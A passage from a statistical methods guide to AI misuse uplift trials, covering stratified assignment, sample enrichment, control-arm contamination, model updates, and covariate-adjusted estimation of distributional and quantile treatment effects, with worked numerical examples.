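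According to the guidelines, domain expertise and AI literacy will probably have the largest influence on how much AI helps. General ability may also matter. In the Active Site trial's subgroup analysis of one task, nonverbal reasoning predicted success in the control arm (odds ratio 1.95, 95 percent interval 1.11 to 3.44), while prior biology experience did not.

If only skilled AI users make large gains, the upper end of the AI arm's distribution will depend heavily on how many of them the experimenters recruit. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to generative AI might gain little, yet succeed after six months of learning to use it. Active Site gave all participants four hours of AI training before assignment, but 40 percent of its AI arm never uploaded an image for the model to analyze.

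The timing of baseline surveys matters because knowing their arm can change participants' answers. Active Site collected its baseline surveys in the fifth session, after participants had started work in their arms. That is fairly harmless for questions about completed courses but riskier for self-ratings, since someone who has just spent a week with a model may rate their AI skills differently. An unaided skill test must come before any work with the AI, because practice could change the result.

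Analysts should never adjust for anything that happens after assignment, such as the number of prompts sent or hours spent with the model. Suppose model B produces large gains for 6 percent of people, all of whom send more than 200 prompts. The control arm sends no prompts, so a comparison of participants with equal numbers of prompts could include only those who sent none, and it would find no effect. Prompt logs are still useful for describing how the highest scorers worked.

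### Stratified assignment

Simple random assignment can divide the participants most likely to succeed unevenly between the arms. Suppose 20 of 200 participants have relevant training. If random assignment puts 100 people in each arm, there is a 24 percent chance that the trained people split 13 to 7 or more unevenly. If trained people are the most likely to succeed, this imbalance could noticeably change the upper end of both arms' outcome distributions.

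Stratified assignment prevents the imbalance. The experimenters sort participants into groups called strata, such as trained and untrained, and then run a separate lottery in each. *On Efficient Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (Byambadalai, Hirata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 people in strata of 30 and 70. Stratified assignment puts 15 people from the first stratum and 35 from the second in each arm. A simple lottery might put 10 and 40 in one arm and 20 and 30 in the other.

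The best variable to stratify on is the one that most strongly predicts a high score, often the skill test. The guidelines recommend this kind of blocked assignment for trials with fewer than 500 people. Active Site stratified only by morning or afternoon session, to ensure enough laboratory space, and left the balance of ability to chance. The arms turned out similar on the characteristics it measured.

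Two to four strata are usually enough. The method of Byambadalai and colleagues trains a separate prediction model for each arm within each stratum, and they warn that covariates become harder to use when there are many strata and few people. With 150 participants, two arms and four strata, each model would be trained on fewer than 20 people. At a 5 percent success rate, about one of them would succeed.

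Stratifying also changes the analysis in two ways. The estimated distribution becomes a weighted average over strata:

F₁(y) = Σ p(s) × F₁(y | s)

Here p(s) is the share of all participants who belong to stratum s, and F₁(y | s) is the share of AI users in that stratum who score at most y. If every stratum has the same fraction of people in the AI arm, the weighted share equals the ordinary share among AI users. The weights matter when the fractions differ. For example, if two-thirds of trained people got the AI but only half of untrained people did, the unweighted AI arm would contain too many trained people and its upper end would look too high.

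Stratified assignment also changes the uncertainty of the estimate. Once half of a stratum has the AI, everyone else in it must be a control, so the arms resemble each other more than they would after independent coin flips. Standard formulas don't account for this. Jiang, Phillips and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Quantile Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomizations* that the resulting tests are too cautious, which makes real effects easier to miss.

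Their remedy first uses the fraction of each stratum that actually received the treatment, even when the planned fraction is known. It then gives every participant a random weight averaging 1, recalculates the quantile effect, and repeats this many times to measure how much the estimate varies. This procedure, a multiplier bootstrap, gives tests the intended error rate in large samples, even if the model that predicts outcomes from covariates is wrong. The proof assumes that every stratum grows along with the trial, so this result may not hold when a stratum has only eight people.

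### Whom to recruit

A success rate of 5 percent describes a particular population, and researchers running misuse trials can rarely recruit the population they want to study. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used students or professionals as stand-ins for malicious actors, and most of the studies relied on convenience samples. Experimenters should at least say whom the participants represent.

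Eligibility rules can exclude the people most likely to gain. In most domains, the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues accepted only people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. This suits a study of novices, but someone just above the upper limit might have been closer to success and needed only modest help from the AI.

If experimenters suspect who will gain most, they can recruit more of them than the population contains. Suppose 10 percent of the population has relevant training, and with the AI, 32 percent of trained people and 2 percent of everyone else cross the concern level. The population rate is then 0.10 × 32 + 0.90 × 2 = 5 percent. Consider two ways of filling an AI arm of 100:

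| | Representative sample | Enriched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained people | 10 and 90 | 50 and 50 |
| Expected crossings | 5 | 17 |
| Rate after reweighting | 5% | 5% |
| Standard error of the population rate | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error of the rate among trained people | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |

The raw rate of 17 percent applies only to the enriched sample. To recover the population rate, analysts use the same weighted average as for stratified assignment, but with each group's share of the population in place of its share of the trial. Each trained person then gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, and each untrained person a weight of 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8. The same weights give the distribution functions of both arms, and therefore the quantiles.

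Enriching the sample with trained people makes the AI arm far more likely to contain several high scorers and more than halves the uncertainty about trained people's success rate. It barely improves the population estimate, which still depends on rare successes among untrained people. If the guess about who gains is wrong, enrichment can make the population estimate less precise. For example, if 5 percent of both trained and untrained people crossed the threshold, the standard error for the population rate would be 2.8 points with the enriched sample and 2.2 with the representative one.

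Reweighting also requires the population shares, which nobody knows for potential attackers. Analysts can report the rate under several assumed shares. In this example, it would be 3.5 percent if trained people made up 5 percent of the population and 8 percent if they made up 20 percent. Reweighting cannot account for a group that the trial excluded.

An enriched sample is usually the better choice when the aim of a trial is to find out whether large gains are possible at all. A representative sample is safer when the population rate is the main result and the experimenters have little idea who will benefit. In either case, they should define the groups before recruiting and stratify assignment by group.

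### AI use in the control arm

Some control participants may use AI despite the rules, which would raise the upper end of the control distribution and make the AI's effect look smaller. If a random 20 percent of controls used model B, the difference in threshold-crossing rates would fall from 5 to 4 percentage points. The effect at the 99th percentile would fall much further, from 36 points to 19, because slightly more than 1 percent of controls would have transformed scores.

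Controls who break the rules and use model B are unlikely to be a random sample of the control arm. People who are determined and already good with AI may be the most likely both to cheat and to gain. If half of the controls whom model B would push over the threshold used it, only 3 percent of the control arm would have broken the rules, but the difference in crossing rates between the arms would halve.

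Preventing controls from using AI therefore matters more for detecting rare gains than for estimating averages. Active Site gave participants laptops that blocked AI tools, messaging apps and email, and it also blocked AI on its network. In exit surveys, 4 of 76 controls still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told controls to use a search setting without AI summaries, but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most participants on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, without performance bonuses. However, participants with no incentive to score highly may not try hard enough to do so.

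Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested keeping the arms physically apart and offering an amnesty after the trial to people who admitted using AI. Some proposed removing those who broke the rules, but that can overstate the effect at the top of the distribution, because it takes determined people out of the control arm while similar people stay in the AI arm. The guidelines instead make the comparison by assigned arm the main result, with an adjustment for actual use as a secondary check. The methods of Byambadalai and colleagues assume that everyone follows their assignment.

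### Model changes during the trial

An AI model can change during a trial. METR counted four new frontier models released during the Active Site trial. Participants in the AI arm received new models on August 7 and August 18, 2025, shortly before the trial ended on August 22. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a stronger model arrived halfway through data collection. Only 11 percent of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

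A model update during the trial can change the top scores a lot even if it changes the average only a little. Suppose half of the AI arm uses one version and 1 percent of them cross the threshold, while the other half uses a later version and 9 percent cross. The overall rate is 5 percent, which is wrong for both versions, and nine in ten of the people who cross used the later one. An update can also lower the top scores. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. More refusals could particularly affect the participants who make the most demanding requests.

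If everyone in the AI arm gets a model update at the same time, the comparison between arms remains fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing set of models. Experimenters who want the effect of one model need the developer to provide a fixed version with fixed safety settings. In both cases, experimenters should log which version each person used in each session. If participants start at different times, experimenters should recruit for both arms throughout the trial and stratify by start period. METR's post suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. Recruiting for both arms throughout such a trial would give each group of AI users controls from the same period.

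## Estimating the adjusted distributions and quantile effects, step by step

The simplest estimate of F₁(y) is the share of the AI arm who scored at most y. That estimate is unbiased, but it doesn't use what the experimenters measured about participants before assignment. If chance put more of the skilled participants in the AI arm, its scores will be too high, and a skill test taken before assignment can be used to estimate roughly by how much. In 2024, Byambadalai and colleagues published a method that makes this correction at every y, using almost any machine-learning model.

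### The procedure

The method turns a distribution into a series of yes-or-no questions. Each participant either scored at most 40 or didn't, and a classifier can predict which from the covariates. The same goes for 41, 42 and every other level. The steps are:

1. Choose a grid of levels y. For a rubric, use every possible score. For finely graded scores, use many closely spaced levels, and include any threshold fixed in advance.
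2. Split all participants at random into folds of about equal size, usually five or ten.
3. For each level, arm and fold, train a classifier on the people in that arm who are outside the fold. It predicts the probability that someone with given covariates scores at most y.
4. Use that classifier to predict for everyone in the held-out fold, including people in the other arm.
5. Average the prediction errors within the arm, then add the average prediction over all participants.

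For the AI arm, step 5 is

F̂₁(y) = (1/n₁) Σ [1{Yᵢ ≤ y} − ĝ₁(y, Xᵢ)] + (1/n) Σ ĝ₁(y, Xᵢ)

where the left-hand sum runs over the n₁ people in the AI arm and the right-hand sum over all n participants. The term 1{Yᵢ ≤ y} is 1 if participant i scored at most y and 0 otherwise. ĝ₁(y, Xᵢ) is the predicted probability that a person with covariates Xᵢ would score at most y with the AI. The control arm has its own classifier, ĝ₀, and its own version of the formula.

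The right-hand sum uses predictions to estimate the share of all trial participants who would score at most y with the AI. The left-hand sum measures the error in those predictions among the participants who had the AI, and corrects for it.

With 50 levels, two arms and five folds, the analyst trains 500 classifiers. In a trial of 150 people, each classifier is trained on about 60 participants.

### Eight participants by hand

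The table gives invented data for eight participants, with invented predictions for the level y = 40. (A real classifier would need far more people to learn from.)

| Person | Arm | Skill test | Score | At most 40? | Predicted probability with AI | Predicted probability without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 8 | 72 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | AI | 7 | 45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | AI | 6 | 38 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
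| 4 | AI | 3 | 31 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Control | 5 | 33 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Control | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 7 | Control | 4 | 35 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 8 | Control | 3 | 24 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Two of the four AI users scored at most 40, so the unadjusted estimate of F₁(40) is 0.50. The adjusted estimate is:

- average error in the AI arm = (−0.40 − 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 4 = −0.10
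- average prediction with AI, all eight people = 5.60 / 8 = 0.70
- F̂₁(40) = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

For the control arm, the unadjusted estimate is 0.75:

- average error in the control arm = (0.15 − 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = −0.15
- average prediction without AI, all eight people = 6.80 / 8 = 0.85
- F̂₀(40) = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70

Without adjustment, 50 percent of AI users and 25 percent of controls scored above 40, a gap of 25 percentage points. With adjustment, the figures are 40 and 30 percent, a gap of 10 points. The average skill score was 6 in the AI arm and 4 in the control arm, so much of the unadjusted gap came from this difference in skill.

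The estimate for the AI arm uses the controls' skill tests but not their scores. The tests help describe the whole group of participants, which the four AI users alone represent badly.

### Why poor predictions do little harm

If the classifier overstates everyone's probability by 0.1, the average prediction rises by 0.1, the average error falls by 0.1, and F̂₁(40) is still 0.60.

A worse classifier might wrongly predict that skilled people are more likely to score at most 40. If it predicted 0.2 plus 0.1 for each point of skill, the average prediction would be 0.80 in the AI arm and 0.70 overall. The estimate would be 0.50 − 0.80 + 0.70 = 0.40, so the adjustment would move it the wrong way. If chance had put the skilled people in the control arm, the same classifier would have pushed the estimate up. These errors cancel over many repetitions of the random assignment, so a bad classifier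 makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The algebra is short. Take any fixed prediction function g and let π be the probability of assignment to the AI arm. The expected value of the estimate is

F₁(y) − E[g(X)] + E[g(X)] = F₁(y)

because random assignment makes the average of g the same, in expectation, in the AI arm as in the whole trial. An analyst who simply averaged the predictions, without the correction for errors, would have no such protection. If the predictions were 0.1 too high, the estimate would be 0.1 too high.

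This follows from orthogonality, which means small errors in the nuisance model have no first-order effect on the estimate. Byambadalai and colleagues verify it by differentiating the estimating equation with respect to the prediction. The prediction enters once with a weight of −1/π for people in the AI arm and once with a weight of 1 for everyone, so the expected derivative is −π/π + 1 = 0.

Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes*, give an exact formula for the bias when the assignment probabilities may also be wrong. If every participant has a score, it reduces to

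bias = E[(ḡ − g)(π̄ − π) / π̄]

where g and π are the true values and ḡ and π̄ are the ones the analyst uses. The two errors multiply. If predictions were 0.2 too high and the analyst used an assignment probability of 0.55 instead of the true 0.50, the bias would be 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.02. In an uplift trial the experimenters set π themselves, so the second error is zero and the product is too. Dropout can undo this, since the probability of having the AI and finishing the trial is no longer something the experimenters chose.

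In practice, a small bias can remain because the formula pools people from different folds, whose predictions come from different classifiers. *High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* (2016), which concerns average effects, removes this bias by calculating the adjusted effect within each fold and then averaging across folds. Analysts can do the same here if every fold contains people from both arms, because the gap between the arms at one level is an average effect on a yes-or-no outcome.

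### Cross-fitting

The argument above treats the prediction function as fixed, so it would fail if a participant's own score was used to train the classifier that predicts that score.

Suppose a very flexible classifier trains on all four AI users in the table and memorizes them. It correctly predicts exactly 0 or 1 for each of them, and gives each control the result of the AI user with the closest skill score. Every control is closest to person 3 or person 4, so those two people's results determine the predictions for the entire control arm. Both scored at most 40, so the classifier predicts 1 for every control. The errors in the AI arm are all zero, so the estimate is the average prediction, 6/8 = 0.75. The calculated standard error would also be too small, because errors of zero would imply that scores contain no noise.

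Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each participant's outcome with a model trained only on other participants. Everyone still contributes to the final estimate because each fold is held out once. Using more folds leaves more people for training each model but requires fitting more classifiers.

Oka and colleagues describe a simpler version without folds, for trials with few covariates, that uses ordinary linear or logistic regression at each level. With few coefficients, the regression has little capacity to overfit. When it includes an intercept, its errors within the arm average exactly zero, so the correction disappears and the estimate is the average prediction over all participants.

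### How good the classifier must be

Byambadalai and colleagues prove that the adjusted estimates are approximately normal in large samples, provided the typical prediction error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of participants n grows. Making the trial 16 times larger must therefore more than halve the error. This is a modest requirement, since the error of a correct logistic regression with a few covariates shrinks like n^(−1/2) and would fall to a quarter with the same increase in size.

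The requirement comes from a general theory that allows for a remainder proportional to the squared prediction error, which becomes negligible at the required rate. The 2026 paper by Hirata and colleagues shows that the predictions can improve more slowly when the assignment probabilities are known. The predictions still have to approach the true probabilities they estimate for the estimate to reach the best possible precision.

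For average effects, *High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* similarly found that, in a linear model with normally distributed covariates, the regression affects the precision of the adjusted estimate only through its prediction error. Analysts can therefore use ordinary cross-validation to choose between, say, a lasso (a regression that drops weak covariates) and a random forest. They should choose without looking at which model gives the larger treatment effect.

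These results don't establish how large n must be in a particular trial. A classifier that predicts badly can make the adjusted estimate less precise than the unadjusted one, so both are worth reporting.

### From distributions to quantiles

The adjusted estimates may not form a proper distribution function, which never falls as y rises and always lies between 0 and 1. The estimates can break both rules because the analyst estimates each level separately, and the correction can be positive at one level and negative at the next. For example, if all AI users scored at most 80, but their average predicted probability of doing so was 0.95 and the average over everyone was 0.97, the estimate at 80 would be 1 − 0.95 + 0.97 = 1.02.

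The usual fix is rearrangement, which sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and assigns them to the levels in that order. Any estimate below 0 then becomes 0, and any above 1 becomes 1. Oka and colleagues suggest rearranging the classifier's predictions for each set of covariates, and the same operation works on the final curve. Sorting doesn't move the curve further from the true distribution overall, because the true values are in increasing order. The next table shows this fix applied to invented estimates from a larger trial.

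| Level | AI arm, estimated | AI arm, repaired | Control arm, estimated | Control arm, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 70 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The estimated quantile is the lowest level at which the repaired estimate reaches the chosen rank. For the 95th percentile, that level is 80 in the AI arm and 50 in the control arm, so the estimated quantile effect is 30 points.

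This grid is too coarse. The AI arm's curve reaches 0.95 between 70 and 80, and the control arm's between 40 and 50, so the effect could be anything from 20 to 40 points. Using every score that occurs in the data as a level avoids the problem but requires training more classifiers. A threshold-crossing rate requires only the estimate at the threshold, so the curve doesn't have to be inverted.

### Standard errors

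Each participant makes a separate contribution to the adjusted estimate, and the spread of these contributions gives the standard error. For the AI arm, participant i's influence function is

ψ₁ᵢ(y) = Aᵢ [1{Yᵢ ≤ y} − ĝ₁(y, Xᵢ)] / π + ĝ₁(y, Xᵢ) − F̂₁(y)

where Aᵢ is 1 for AI users and 0 for controls, and π is the share of participants in the AI arm. These values average zero. The standard error of F̂₁(y) is the square root of their mean square divided by n.

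For the difference between arms, the analyst subtracts each participant's control-arm value ψ₀ᵢ(y) from ψ₁ᵢ(y), then does the same calculation on the differences. In the eight-person example, the adjusted gap at 40 is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.31, and the unadjusted gap is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.33. A sample of eight is far too small to support any conclusion.

A quantile is harder. Its standard error is approximately

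standard error of F̂₁ at the quantile / density of scores at the quantile

The density is the slope of the distribution function. A small vertical error moves the quantile only slightly where the curve is steep, but a long way where it is nearly flat.

A small group of high scorers produces flat stretches. Model B, which adds 50 points to the scores of a random 6 percent of people, has a density of only 0.0015 per point at its 95th percentile. In an AI arm of 100 people, that is about one participant for every seven points. Estimating a density from so few scores requires choosing how widely to smooth them, and that choice can change the standard error a lot.

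### The multiplier bootstrap

A bootstrap recalculates the estimate many times, and retraining hundreds of classifiers each time would be slow. The multiplier bootstrap of Byambadalai and colleagues leaves the classifiers alone and disturbs the influence functions instead:

F̂₁*(y) = F̂₁(y) + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ ψ₁ᵢ(y)

Here ξᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn separately for each participant. The analyst uses the same ξᵢ at every level and in both arms, so each set of draws produces a pair of complete distribution functions. The analyst then repairs and inverts both functions and subtracts the resulting quantiles to get one simulated quantile effect. The spread of a thousand or more such effects gives a standard error, so there is no need to estimate the density.

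Byambadalai and colleagues measure that spread by dividing the interquartile range of the simulated values by 1.35, the interquartile range of a standard normal distribution. A few extreme draws have little influence on this measure.

### Simultaneous bands

An ordinary 95 percent interval applies to one quantile level chosen in advance, not to a level picked from 50 because its estimated effect is the most striking. A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the entire true curve of quantile effects in 95 percent of trials.

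The same bootstrap draws provide the critical value for the band. In each draw, the analyst divides the change in the estimate at each level by the standard error at that level and records the largest absolute result. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual 1.96, so the band extends that many standard errors above and below the estimate at every level.

Simultaneous bands are moderately wider than ordinary intervals. In simulations with 2,000 participants, Hirata and colleagues (2026) found that the bands were 26 percent wider on average for a five-category outcome and 32 percent wider for a continuous outcome at six levels. The nominal 95 percent bands contained all the true values in 95.1 and 93.8 percent of repetitions, respectively. All of these intervals rely on large-sample approximations, which can fail when only a few people score near the top.

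### Inverting a band

A band for the distribution function also gives a band for the quantiles, again without needing the density. The 95th percentile is the score at which F₁ reaches 0.95, so it could be any score where the band includes 0.95. To find these scores, the analyst draws a horizontal line at 0.95 and keeps the scores where the line passes through the band.

If model B has 100 people in the AI arm and the estimated distribution equals the true one, the estimated 95th percentile is 70.3. With ordinary 95 percent intervals at each level and no covariates, the horizontal line enters the intervals at a score of 46 and leaves them at 84. This inverted interval is shorter above the estimate than below it because the curve is almost flat below 70 and steepens above 70 as it passes through the helped group's scores. The density formula uses only the slope at the estimate, so it gives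 a symmetric interval of 70.3 plus or minus 28.4, or 42 to 99, even if the analyst knows the true density.

The analyst can get an interval for a quantile effect by combining the intervals from both arms. Its lower end is the bottom of the AI arm's interval minus the top of the control arm's, and its upper end is the top of the AI arm's interval minus the bottom of the control arm's. If each arm's interval has 97.5 percent coverage, the combined interval has at least 95 percent. For model B with 100 people per arm, it runs from −6 to 43 points, and the true effect is 23.9. This is somewhat wider than necessary because the errors in the two arms are unlikely to be extreme in opposite directions at once.

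The approach also works when many people share the same score. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed it for discrete outcomes in 2020. Rubric scores have no density, so the usual formula for a quantile's standard error is undefined.

### Three other estimators

In 2007, Sergio Firpo published an earlier method for estimating quantile effects that uses covariates to predict who was in the AI arm instead of predicting scores. The analyst estimates each person's probability of being in their arm from the covariates, weights each person by one divided by that probability, and takes a weighted quantile in each arm. In a randomized trial the true probability is known, but the estimated one is more useful because it reflects chance covariate differences between the arms.

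In the eight-person example, four people are skilled, meaning they have a skill score of 5 or more. Three of them had the AI, so each gets a weight of 4/3. Of the four less skilled people, only person 4 had it, so that person gets a weight of 4. The weighted estimate of F₁(40) is (4/3 + 4) / 8 = 0.67. This corrects for the imbalance in skill, but person 4 now has half of the AI arm's total weight. Weighting is a good choice when there are a few coarse covariates and plenty of people in each group, and it is also useful when assignment truly depended on the covariates.

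Jiang and colleagues adjust the quantile directly. If the arms have the same assignment probability throughout, their estimate of the AI arm's quantile at rank τ is the score q at which

share of AI arm scoring at most q − (average p̂ in AI arm − average p̂ overall) = τ

Here p̂ is the predicted probability that a person scores at or below the AI arm's τ quantile. The left side looks like the adjusted distribution function, except that p̂ stays fixed as q changes. It therefore never falls as q rises, so estimating a single quantile requires no rearrangement. The quantile inside p̂ is unknown, so the analyst must first make a preliminary estimate of it.

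Their method suits stratified trials with continuous scores, where the analyst cares about a few ranks. It uses the linear coefficients that minimize the variance of the estimated quantile effect. Since every coefficient could be set to zero, the estimate is at least as precise as the unadjusted one in large samples. An analyst who prefers logistic regression can include its predictions as a covariate in this linear step and get the same guarantee. In their simulations, using the planned treatment fraction in each stratum instead of the actual one made standard errors 35 percent larger on average.

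Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Masatoshi Uehara (2024) propose a localized debiased method for flexible machine-learning nuisance models whose predictions depend on the unknown quantile. It uses part of the training data to make a rough first guess at the quantile, another part to train a classifier at that one value, and the held-out people to compute the final estimate. Because of orthogonality, errors in the first guess have little effect on the final estimate. The method takes much less computing than modeling the whole distribution, but it splits the data an extra time, and a trial with 75 people per arm hardly has enough data for that.

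| Method | What the nuisance model predicts | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted distributions (Byambadalai and colleagues) | Scoring at most y, at every level | Threshold-crossing rates, rubric scores, or the whole distribution |
| Weighting (Firpo) | Being in the AI arm | A few coarse covariates, or assignment that depended on covariates |
| Adjusted quantiles (Jiang and colleagues) | Scoring at or below the arm's quantile | Stratified trials, continuous scores and a few ranks |
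| Localized debiased method (Kallus, Mao and Uehara) | Scoring at or below a first guess at the quantile | One or two ranks, many covariates and thousands of participants |

For most uplift trials, the adjusted distributions are the best starting point. They give the threshold-crossing rate directly, they work for any ordered outcome, and the quantile effects can be computed from the same estimates.

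### Simulations

Byambadalai and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 participants, repeating each 1,000 times. Each participant had 100 covariates, 50 of which affected the outcome. They compared estimates at the nine deciles of the outcome with no adjustment, with adjustment by linear regression, and with adjustment by a logistic lasso with five folds.

With 5,000 participants, the lasso reduced the typical error in the estimated gap between the two distribution functions by about 40 to 50 percent, compared with about 15 to 35 percent for linear regression. For quantile effects, the reductions were 37 to 50 percent with the lasso and 13 to 35 percent with linear regression. Even with 500 participants, the bias was at most 2 percent of the true value for the distribution functions and 4 percent for the quantile effects.

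Halving the error is equivalent to quadrupling the number of participants. However, the simulation's equations imply that the covariates explained about 94 percent of the variance in outcomes within each arm, much more than a skill test and a background survey will explain. The simulated treatment also added one point to everybody's outcome, like hypothetical model A, and the researchers examined no rank above the 90th percentile. The simulation therefore doesn't test how well the method finds a small group with large gains.

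A later simulation of stratified trials by Byambadalai and colleagues let the treatment effect vary with the covariates. With 1,000 participants, the adjusted intervals were shorter than the unadjusted ones and still slightly conservative. When the adjustment used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 97 to 99 percent of the time.

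### The water-use experiment

The 2024 paper's main real example is a 2007 experiment on household water use in Cobb County, Georgia. Some households received a message that appealed to the public good and compared their consumption with their neighbors', while others received nothing. Byambadalai and colleagues reanalyzed data from 78,500 households, using monthly consumption over the previous year as 12 covariates. They used gradient boosting with ten folds to estimate the distribution of summer water use at every level from 0 to 200 thousand gallons.

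The message moved households from high to moderate consumption, with more using 20 to 40 thousand gallons and fewer using 60 to 110 thousand. Adjustment made the intervals noticeably narrower, especially between about 15 and 110 thousand gallons. The drop in households using 70 to 80 thousand gallons was statistically significant only after adjustment. The researchers did not report quantile effects because consumption was recorded in whole thousands of gallons.

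These conditions favor adjustment, because last year's water use predicts this year's very well and the experiment was hundreds of times larger than a typical uplift trial. The stratified method's example, a microcredit experiment in Mongolia with 611 participants, is closer in size. Adjustment reduced the standard errors there by 1 to 13 percent across revenue levels, and 7 percent on average. That was enough to make one finding significant. Group loans lowered the share of people with no business revenue by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6. The original study had found no significant effect on average revenue.

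### Extensions and software

Training a separate classifier for every level is slow and wastes information, since whatever predicts a score above 60 probably also predicts a score above 65. *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects with Multi-Task Neural Networks* (Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2025) trains one neural network per arm and fold to predict all levels together. The network produces a non-negative amount for each level and adds these amounts from the lowest level to the highest, so its predictions never fall as y rises. The final adjusted curve can still fall because the correction for errors may vary between levels, so the analyst may need rearrangement.

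In simulations with 1,000 participants, the joint network reduced the mean squared error by 50 to 65 percent, and so the typical error by 29 to 41 percent. Separate networks and linear regression reduced the mean squared error by 12 to 50 percent. On the water-use data, the joint network ran in 127 seconds, compared with 1,888 seconds for separate networks. It helped most above 100 thousand gallons, where a separate classifier had few examples to learn from because fewer than 5 percent of households used that much water.

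The researchers also applied the method to an experiment with 4.3 million users of a Japanese streaming service. Promoting a comedy program raised average viewing time by 5.9 percent. The distributions showed that the increase came mainly from people who would not otherwise have watched the program, many of whom stopped after a short time.

The 2026 paper by Hirata and colleagues addresses trials in which human grading is expensive. An AI grader scores every participant's work, human experts grade only a random subset, and the estimates are for the human grades alone. The paper's method adds another layer of prediction and correction, in which one classifier predicts the human grade from the covariates and another predicts it from the covariates and the AI grade. The procedure then uses the human grades to correct both classifiers' errors. The AI grader can be biased or use a different scale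 without biasing the result, as long as the analyst knows how the researchers chose the work for human grading.

With human grades for a fifth of 2,000 simulated participants, this reduced the mean squared error by 8 to 21 percent compared with using covariates alone. The reduction was 10 to 22 percent when the researchers repeatedly simulated a trial comparing two language models on 695 prompts with 200 human ratings. In a single simulated trial, however, the estimated standard errors ranged from 5 percent lower to 3 percent higher, depending on the level. In an uplift trial, the method would be most useful when participants write long answers that few experts can grade. Other papers from 2026 extend distributional methods to outcomes that appear long after the trial and to populations that differ from the participants.

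The method's developers have released R code for the 2024 paper and a Python library, dte-adj, which includes the neural-network version. An analyst can also write the basic procedure in a few dozen lines with any standard classifier. The library saves work mainly on the bootstrap and the simultaneous bands.

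## How much covariate adjustment helps at the top of the distribution

The covariates in the water-use experiment predicted the outcome unusually well. In an uplift trial, the important outcome is whether someone crosses a concern level, and few people do. Covariates usually predict this poorly, so adjustment adds little precision at the top of the distribution even when it adds a lot at the median.

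### The variance saved

Let p₁(x) be the probability that someone with covariates x crosses the threshold with the AI, p₀(x) the probability without it, and s(x) their sum. If a trial has n participants in two equal arms and the analyst knows these probabilities, the adjusted estimate simplifies to

adjusted difference = unadjusted difference − ½ × (average s in AI arm − average s in control arm)

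The extra term has a variance of Var[s(X)]/n, and its covariance with the unadjusted difference is also Var[s(X)]/n. Subtracting it therefore adds one such amount to the variance and removes two:

variance saved = Var[p₁(X) + p₀(X)] / n

Hammerschmied, Stock and Schnuerch (2026), in *Quantifying and Calibrating Precision Gain From Covariate Adjustment in Clinical Trials*, derive a general version for unequal arms and for ratios. They show that the saving it gives is the most any standard estimator can achieve with the same covariates in a large trial.

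The unadjusted variance is 2(V₁ + V₀)/n, where V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the crossing indicator in the two arms (the crossing rate times one minus the rate). If no control participant crosses, p₀ and V₀ are zero and

proportional saving = Var[p₁(X)] / 2V₁ = R²/2

where R² is the share of crossing variance that covariates explain in the AI arm. Only half of the explained variance disappears because adjustment corrects for chance differences between the arms, but not between the trial's participants and the population they represent. With unequal arms, the saving is R² times the share of participants in the control arm. Putting two-thirds of people in the AI arm would reduce it to a third of R².

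### Three cases

Suppose nobody crosses without the AI. With it, half of people have an 8 percent chance and half have a 2 percent chance:

- crossing variance = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- variance of the probabilities = 0.03² = 0.0009
- R² = 0.0009 / 0.0475 = 1.9 percent, so adjustment saves about 1 percent

Now take a threshold at the median, where half of people have a 70 percent chance of crossing and half have a 30 percent chance, in both arms:

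- crossing variance = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- variance of the probabilities = 0.2² = 0.04
- R² = 0.04 / 0.25 = 16 percent, and adjustment saves all 16 percent because the covariates predict equally well in both arms

Finally, suppose again that nobody crosses without the AI, but that with it a tenth of people have an even chance and the rest have none:

- crossing variance = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- variance of the probabilities = 0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0225
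- R² = 0.0225 / 0.0475 = 47 percent, so adjustment saves about 24 percent

These gains in precision are equivalent to recruiting 1, 19 and 31 percent more participants. With 100 people per arm, the standard error of a 5-point difference in crossing rates would fall from 2.18 points to 2.17 with the 8-and-2 split, and to 1.90 if only a tenth of people had any chance of crossing.

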